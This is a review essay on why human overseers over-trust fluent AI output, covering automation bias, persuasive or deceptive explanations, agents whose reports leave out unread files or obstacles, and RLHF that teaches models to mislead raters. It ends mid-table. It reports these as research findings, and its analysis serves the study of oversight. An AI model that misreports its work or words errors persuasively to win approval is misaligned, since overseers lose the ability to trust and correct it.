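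The article's opening example fits this account less well. A manager writes emails in Hebrew, has a model translate them into Thai, and sends them to colleagues in Thailand without being able to check the tone. According to the article, the fluency of the output makes checking feel almost unnecessary. But if he cannot judge the Thai, he cannot tell whether it is fluent. Convenience, or the absence of complaints so far, would explain his behaviour better.

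### The Epistemia thesis

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader argument about what it calls Epistemia, "the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A search engine gives users a list of documents to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer that no longer shows any disagreement between the sources. Users feel that they know something without having done the work that would justify believing it.

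The paper traces the problem to the way models build text from likely continuations, which it compares to a random walk through a network of words. It argues that this process selects for likelihood and never separates true statements from false ones. Models give accurate answers when likely wording happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a retrieved document, constrains it. On this view, larger models write more convincingly without getting better at checking what they write, so the danger grows as they improve.

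This description of the mechanism doesn't fully support the paper's claim, because the facts can affect which words are likely. A model that gives "Chile" a high probability after "Osorno is in" probably does so because most people who wrote about Osorno knew where it was. If likely continuations on a subject are usually true, a model that selects them will usually be right, and not by accident.

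The paper also says that models have no internal signal of uncertainty, and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words carry no information about its state. The results from Steyvers and colleagues contradict the first claim. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, and GPT-4o's probabilities came from a simple check of its own answer. The results support the second claim better, because the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. However, the gap between what the probabilities showed and what readers could tell narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, so the gap isn't inevitable in language models.

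According to the paper, Epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. Credibility excess differs because a reader who trusts a model as much as its record supports has no excess, even if she evaluates nothing. People trust railway timetables this way without harm. But an overseer's job is to evaluate, and if she approves whatever reads well, she will approve nearly everything a fluent model writes.

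In the invented example, the human rule failed because the model was fluent in 97% of its wrong answers. If the figure were 60%, a fluent answer would deserve about 71% belief, and the excess would fall to about 4 points. The figure might be lower like this for long arguments, where a mistake in one step can produce a visible contradiction in another. A lower figure is less likely for short factual answers, since a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one.

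Readers of the ordinary explanations scored slightly above 0.5, so they had some basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, whether in the prose or in their own knowledge. Researchers could test whether a current model's style is informative by asking people to rate how well its answers read, without showing them which are correct, and then comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers. Each kind of work would need its own test, because the same style may make errors easier to spot in a proof but harder to spot in a legal note.

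## Automation bias and how it differs from belief in fluent answers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite evidence against it. People made this kind of error long before automated systems could write fluent text. A cockpit computer, for example, might show only a warning light or a short instruction. An overseer with automation bias may approve the same wrong answers as one who finds fluent wording convincing, but for different reasons.

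### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka calls omission and commission in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because an automated aid failed to report it. She makes a commission error when she follows an aid's instruction without verifying it or despite contradictory information. A code reviewer makes an omission error if she overlooks a security hole because her scanning tool did not flag it. She makes a commission error if she follows the tool's instruction to delete a file that the program needs.

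Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. About half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students who had it knew that it made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

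Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, the aid improved overall results. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84.

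The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but the students put each figure at about 82%. People can therefore underrate a machine and still follow it too readily. A student who obeyed a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge may not have had a credibility excess, because her only evidence was the aid's good record. Her mistake resembles that of the daughter in Lackey's example, who believed the cat was indoors because she forgot to check.

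A related term, complacency, means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, and explained both largely by attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The students in the flight experiment had to work the joystick continuously, so every glance at a gauge took their eyes off the target. Checking a reliable aid less often can be a sensible way to divide attention, depending on how much harm a missed event would do.

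But students might also have looked at the gauges and discounted them. To test this, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they are flying a plane, hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally went with whichever source they were told was more reliable. In a similar story about a car, another 69 students averaged −0.01.

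Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the flight task probably came from failing to check, since people showed no general preference for the computer when they saw both readings. But the stories were much easier than the flights, because they gave exact reliabilities and nobody had to steer while deciding.

### Deference and belief

Alberdi (2009) objects to terms such as "over-reliance" because they can hide several different causes. Training, a popular response, does not address all of them. Distinguishing between these causes matters for written answers too.

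Suppose two lawyers approve the same wrong research note. One has read it and finds its orderly argument convincing, so she may well have a credibility excess. Her colleague has barely read it, but he knows the firm's software is usually right and doesn't have a free afternoon to check the cases. He may have no credibility excess, since he might put the chance that the note is right at 75% if asked, which could be accurate. Clumsier writing would make her more doubtful but would hardly affect him. A link to the relevant page of each judgment would help him, but would help her only if she felt a need to look.

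Deference like his can be strong even when the machine produces almost no text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for reporting breast-cancer findings. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

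| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Fluent prose cannot explain this, because each suggestion was only a category. The machine's authority may not explain it either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people's judgements significantly worse whichever label it had. Perhaps people sometimes defer to any ready-made answer, whether or not they think it came from a machine.

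According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is plausible that fluent language models make automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. An experiment could do so by varying the stated source, the wording and the time needed to check an answer. Lawyers would receive research notes, some right and some wrong. Each note would be attributed to either a colleague or an AI system and written either clearly or clumsily, with the same claims and citations in both versions. Checking it would take either one minute, with the relevant passages marked, or twenty minutes. The researchers would assign the eight combinations at random.

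Here are some invented false acceptance rates for such an experiment:

| Named author and wording | One minute to check | Twenty minutes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, clumsy | 20% | 35% |
| Colleague, clear | 30% | 50% |
| AI, clumsy | 20% | 40% |
| AI, clear | 30% | 55% |

The researchers would find the effect of the AI label by comparing each AI figure with the figure for a colleague's note of the same wording and checking time. The average difference is 2.5 percentage points. The same method gives 12.5 points for clear wording and 20 for slow checking. Researchers who compared only clear, slow-to-check AI notes with clumsy, quick-to-check colleagues' notes would find a difference of 35 points. They might call all of it automation bias, although the label accounts for only 2.5 points.

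Acceptance rates alone would not show how strongly the lawyers believed the notes. The researchers would also have to ask them how likely each note was to be right, and record whether they opened the cited cases. If making checking slower raised acceptance but not stated belief, it would have changed reliance without creating credibility excess. If clear wording raised belief in right and wrong notes equally, the added belief would have no basis in the evidence. The lawyers would also need to know that colleagues and AI were equally accurate. Otherwise, a label saying whether a note came from a colleague or AI would be evidence of its accuracy, and responding to the label could be reasonable.

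The causes may also interact. In the invented figures, clear wording matters more when checking is slow. A lawyer who finds a note convincing may see no reason to spend even one minute checking it, and her failure to check would then look like complacency even though it came from belief.

### The annotation experiment

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort of correcting an answer while keeping the source and wording the same. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment in discussing automation bias. In it, 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Some participants, chosen at random, could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had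 to enter the right one.

People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work gave them no reason to believe the AI more, so it probably affected their actions more than their beliefs. It may also have helped some of them discover, while looking for the right figure, that the AI had already given it.

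A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject figures. If only one in ten had been wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections might have cancelled out their advantage in accuracy.

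Participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, but only 31% when recognising the error required applying the definitions in the instructions. Because nobody worked without suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of the uncorrected errors were due to deference and how many people would have made by themselves.

Low motivation may explain some findings of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they offered half their participants a chance at a bonus, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the top tenth would receive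 it.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads even physicians, who have both expertise and reasons to care. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

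Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors, so if scores dropped only in those three, they dropped by about 28 points there. Physicians given the flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

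NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this vulnerability a "fluency trap" and reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. But both groups had recommendations from the same chatbot, and the trial varied only whether those recommendations contained errors. It therefore cannot show whether physicians erred because of fluent wording, deference to AI or ignorance of the right diagnosis. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the difference between the groups could come from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice doing harm.

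*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. This suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. The review also reports that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify, which fits the explanation that they defer because checking takes effort.

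Harm was less frequent in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to agreeing with the AI about whether the figure was above 25%. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate was about the same under time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

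Chanda and colleagues separate cases where the system's advice could help from cases where it could do harm. When dermatology physicians were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians who deferred indiscriminately would have changed their minds much more often in both situations.

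These physicians were responding to the cited sources. When they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, they adopted 77% of the correct answers that contradicted their own, but only 34% when they thought none did. Apparent support from a source also made them more likely to give up a right answer, as the earlier figures on wrong answers showed. This looks more like belief based on evidence, some of it misleading, than deference to a machine.

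### Algorithm aversion

The physician reached a wrong answer in 33 of the 50 cases in which the system was right but she saw no supporting source. This may look like algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust or override an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans overall.

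Algorithm aversion is the counterpart of automation bias, and the corresponding error in belief is a credibility deficit. But a person can reject good advice without giving the system less credibility than it deserves. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the system was right only 66% of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer saw no supporting source for it. Physicians working without help were right on 71% of all questions, so a physician who trusted her own judgement over an unsupported answer was not unreasonable. A person may also believe an algorithm and override it anyway, perhaps because she would have to answer for the result.

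Some people override good advice more often than they follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, significantly lower than the rate of algorithm aversion in both. But the experiment covered only commission errors, not problems people miss because a system stays silent. Such silence is common when an agent works alone.

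### Defects that pass the visible checks

An AI agent often hands over finished work, and its overseer has to decide what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me*, starting with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some said they had noticed their lack of care only when something went wrong. One had accepted the AI's work until it cited an article that did not exist.

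The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks each. An agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions.

For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect in two others, where the checks failed and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. For example, code meant to calculate a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

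Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, averaging 4.30 for successes and 4.12 for failures in the first three tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the last three. The time they spent was a better guide to success, averaging 10.8 minutes for successes and 5.8 for failures.

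A rough calculation suggests that participants were too confident. The agent's first version passed the visible checks in 143 tasks with usable results. Assuming nobody broke code that was already correct, 100 of these tasks, or about 70%, ended in a correct solution. A rating out of five is not a probability, and participants couldn't have known at first that silent defects would be so common. But their confidence stayed about the same in the next three tasks after they saw their results for the first three.

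Few participants had stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were too general to reveal much, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks, participants tested a risk specific to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They failed to recognise what the evidence meant in five of the 35, and recognised the defect but did not fix it in four. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

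Skitka's explanation that people fail to look therefore covers only part of what went wrong in this study. Most participants checked the agent's work, but they often checked the wrong things. One explained that after running the tests and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Passing was some evidence that the code worked, but very weak evidence that it met requirements the checks did not cover. The study did not vary the agent's wording, its label or the effort needed to check its work, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

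Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. These results come from only 12 and six people respectively. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, not conclusive. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that set of three tasks.

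Participants improved after seeing their results, catching 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. They checked no more often than before, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement. The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

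### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

Someone who delegates a longer task may read only the agent's report on it. She relies on the report to learn of any problem, much as the students relied on their aid to learn of events. But some of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested did not mention the files they had left unread. An agent might also fail to mention something that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

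Such an omission can create credibility excess even in an overseer who has judged earlier reports correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent meets a serious obstacle in 20% of its tasks, and that its developer replaces the model it runs on. The old model mentions 90% of these obstacles and never invents one. If its report mentions none, the chance that there was one anyway is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

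A new model mentions only half of the obstacles it meets. When its report mentions none, the chance is

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 11.1%

An overseer who knows the model has changed but assumes its reports are as complete as before will be about 98% confident that nothing blocked the work, though her evidence may support much less confidence. If the new model leaves half the obstacles it meets out of its reports, her confidence is almost nine percentage points too high. She may not notice this from the reports alone, because one that omits an obstacle may read exactly like one from a task that went well, but she could discover it by comparing a sample of reports with the agent's logs.

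## Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An overseer who doubts an answer can ask the system to explain it. If the answer is wrong, the explanation should help her see that, perhaps by revealing a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A good explanation helps her accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

An explanation can make an overseer more willing to accept whatever answer it supports, right or wrong. Suppose she accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 85% and 65% with them. If the system is right on 90% of questions, explanations raise her share of correct judgements from 68% to 80%, but if it is right on only half, her share stays at 60%. She accepts more wrong answers in both cases, and researchers who look only at overall accuracy could mistake the first result for better oversight.

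### Checkable and merely believable explanations

A merely believable explanation raises a reader's confidence in an answer without helping her test it, whereas a checkable one lets her find out whether the answer is right with less effort than working it out herself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people with AI advice will do better than both the AI and people alone only if the explanations are checkable. One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the system could have explained a wrong answer equally well.

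A persuasive explanation usually can't hide a wrong answer about a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the route to the solution of a computational problem that is slow to solve but quick to check. Checking the route doesn't rule out another way out if the line crosses a wall, or a nearer exit if the route is valid.

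A cited source may not let the reader check the answer it is meant to support. If a trusted encyclopaedia says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, that settles where he was born. Fok and Weld contrast this with an AI that calls a hostile film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends in disappointment. A genuine legal citation can mislead a lawyer in the same way.

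A plausible medical rationale often makes a diagnosis believable without giving the reader a way to check it. Suppose a system diagnoses a blood clot in the lung because the patient is short of breath and has just had surgery. A doctor can confirm both facts and still not know whether the patient has a clot or pneumonia, because the facts fit either diagnosis. If the system pointed to the clot on a scan, a radiologist could check it, but a patient could not.

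A separate concern is whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives influenced the model's answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that the rationales for correct clinical answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because a proof is just as good even if the model found the answer some other way. They seem right about that, but a doctor who wants to know whether the model will handle the next patient correctly needs to know what its answers depend on.

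### Explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Many early experiments used an AI that was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI whose accuracy was closer to that of the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions of the kind used for law school admission. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and a confidence percentage, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the text that favoured the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, which the researchers had prepared whether that answer was right or wrong.

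On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting for that answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes there without help, and participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have become wary of the AI.

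Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by a chatbot. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. Some participants saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. Others saw a paragraph that GPT-3.5 generated from the same passages, with a verdict on whether the claim was true and an explanation. The model's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when the model was right and when it was wrong.

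| What people saw | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they accepted its answer 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. A fifth group, which read arguments for both sides, was misled less often by the model's errors but benefited less when it was right.

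At the rates in the table, readers are more accurate with explanations than with passages only if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. A current model would probably exceed that, but a reader who accepts 65% of its wrong answers is still a poor check on them. Each group had only 16 people, so these figures are rough.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in New York. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer clues to the remaining errors.

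### Deceptive explanations

GPT-3.5's wrong explanations were mistakes, but a model can also argue for a falsehood because someone told it to. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, wrongly about half the time, and people could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. One false headline said Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive reason described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

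A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive reason added another 0.32. Wrong labels and deceptive reasons also lowered belief in true headlines. The honest and deceptive reasons did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not use these features to tell them apart. People were less inclined to believe a false headline when the reason, even if true, would not have established it. Those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who said they knew the topic believed false headlines more when they saw deceptive reasons.

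Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this may not mean the deceptive explanations were better arguments. The comparison counted changes in either direction. If someone already doubts a false headline, an honest explanation that agrees with her can change her rating only a little, while a deceptive one that contradicts her can change it much more.

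Newer models can persuade people of false claims in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of argument changed average belief substantially, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. Arguing against the theory did, however, produce more large changes in belief. A later correction also reversed the effect of arguing for the theory, which is encouraging where someone knows that a correction is needed.

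### Displayed reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see the full text or a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge an answer when they can follow the reasoning but can't solve the problem. High-school graduates judged answers by DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, to hard entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The table compares four groups of 25 people.

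| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74% | 58% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that displayed reasoning increased acceptance whether or not the answer was right. Only the argument written afterwards raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and since each figure is based on about 100 judgements, a rise of four points could easily be chance.

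However, readers judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they said it had not helped. Perhaps some people called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

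In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning to see which ones readers caught. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69% of the pieces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the sound pieces, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. Missing steps were the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning.

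In a study of moral questions by Park and colleagues, confident wording cut the odds that a reader would flag an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording. Readers agreed with the model and trusted it about as much either way, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a hard case because readers can seldom look up the right answer. Errors may be easier to catch in other subjects.

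Asking another model to look for the errors would not fully solve the problem. The models that Park and colleagues tested were also worst at noticing missing steps. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false assurances swayed models auditing code more easily than false alarms did.

### Citations

A citation lets a reader check an answer without relying on the model's own account, but only if the reader reads the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often did not verify linked sources, and other work in which people engaged more with evidence built into the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that trust was significantly higher when citations were present. Like fluency, a link that nobody opens is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers include links more often than wrong answers do.

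Sources can do more than explanations to keep people from relying on wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

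People in this experiment also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. That finding is weaker, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

Someone who does read the sources can still go wrong, as some of the dermatology physicians did when a source seemed to support the system's wrong answer. But apparent support was generally good evidence that the system was right. Chanda and colleagues found that when most raters saw at least one supporting source, the system was right on 93% of questions, far more often than on other questions. In 144 cases, a physician disagreed with the system, one of the two was right, and the physician saw a supporting source. The system was right in 121 of those cases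 (84%). A physician who deferred in such a case may therefore not have given the system excess credibility, even if her final answer was wrong.

### Whether the cost of checking explains the results

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the view that explanations inevitably fail to prevent overreliance, meaning the acceptance of an AI's wrong answers. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right. An explanation gives people little reason to check if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. For example, an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer saves little effort if the reader must read the whole passage to verify it.

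They tested this with mazes, where they could control how much effort the task took. An AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, which were much harder to solve unaided, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the highlighting.

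A route written out as a list of turns was harder to check and did no better than the AI's answer alone. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. In another of the experiments, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged the explanations to be checkable, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. But Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations were checkable. One of the five tasks also comes from the experiment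 by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants may have done well on the exam questions by answering the ones they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

The effort of checking explains why many explanations don't help, but it doesn't fully explain why some do harm. An explanation that is hard to check should have no effect, as was the case with the written routes. The explanations in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues instead made people more likely to accept errors. A paragraph of argument, unlike a list of turns, gives or seems to give people a reason to believe the answer.

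Belief and cost can be part of the same calculation. Checking an answer is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × d × L > k

where c is the overseer's belief that the answer is right, d is the chance that a check would expose a wrong answer, L is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake would cost a lawyer 60 minutes of work, a five-minute check would expose it 80% of the time, and she is 80% confident in the answer. Checking would save her 9.6 minutes on average, so it is worth five. If a persuasive explanation raises her confidence to 95%, checking would save only 2.4 minutes, and she will reasonably skip it given what she believes. A checkable explanation works the other way, by lowering k or raising d.

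The formula may also explain why a bonus helped in the mazes but had no detectable effect on the people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' study. A bonus raises L, but a higher L makes little difference if d is small, and those participants had few ways to expose a wrong answer.

However, an account that includes both belief and the effort of checking could explain almost any result after the fact. It could attribute more acceptance of wrong answers to persuasive explanations and less acceptance to explanations that were easy to check. A fair test would measure the two factors separately. Researchers could time one group as they verify each answer, ask another how convincing they find each explanation, and use both measures to predict which wrong answers a third group accepts. The maze experiments varied the effort of checking but used no persuasive prose, while Danry and colleagues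 varied the prose but did not measure the effort.

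## What training on human approval does to credibility

When a rater believes a persuasive but wrong answer, developers record her approval and use it to train a model to write similar answers. If she gives excess credibility to well-written errors, this training rewards the model for presenting its errors fluently.

### Correctness, ratings and predicted ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards an answer can earn. The first is for correctness, which is what developers want to reward, but establishing it may take several experts working without a time limit. The second is a human rating, which is easier to obtain but reflects only what the rater noticed in the minutes available. The third is a reward model's estimate of that rating, which is easier still to obtain and is usually what the language model learns from.

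A language model can sometimes raise the estimate of human approval in ways that no person would approve of. In an early case that Wen and colleagues cite, training on an automatic score for summaries produced text that people could barely read, a problem that anyone who looked at it would have noticed. The problem is harder to notice when the reward model has learned the raters' weaknesses. Whatever raises its estimate then tends to raise real ratings too, so a developer who checks the model by asking people will see an improvement.

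In this example with invented figures, raters approve 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers in plain wording and 70% of wrong answers in fluent wording. A model is right 60% of the time and words its wrong answers plainly, so raters approve 70% of its output (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40). The table compares two ways training could change the model.

| Model | Right answers | Approval | Share of approved answers that are right |
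|---|---|---|---|
| Original, wrong answers plain | 60% | 70% | 77% |
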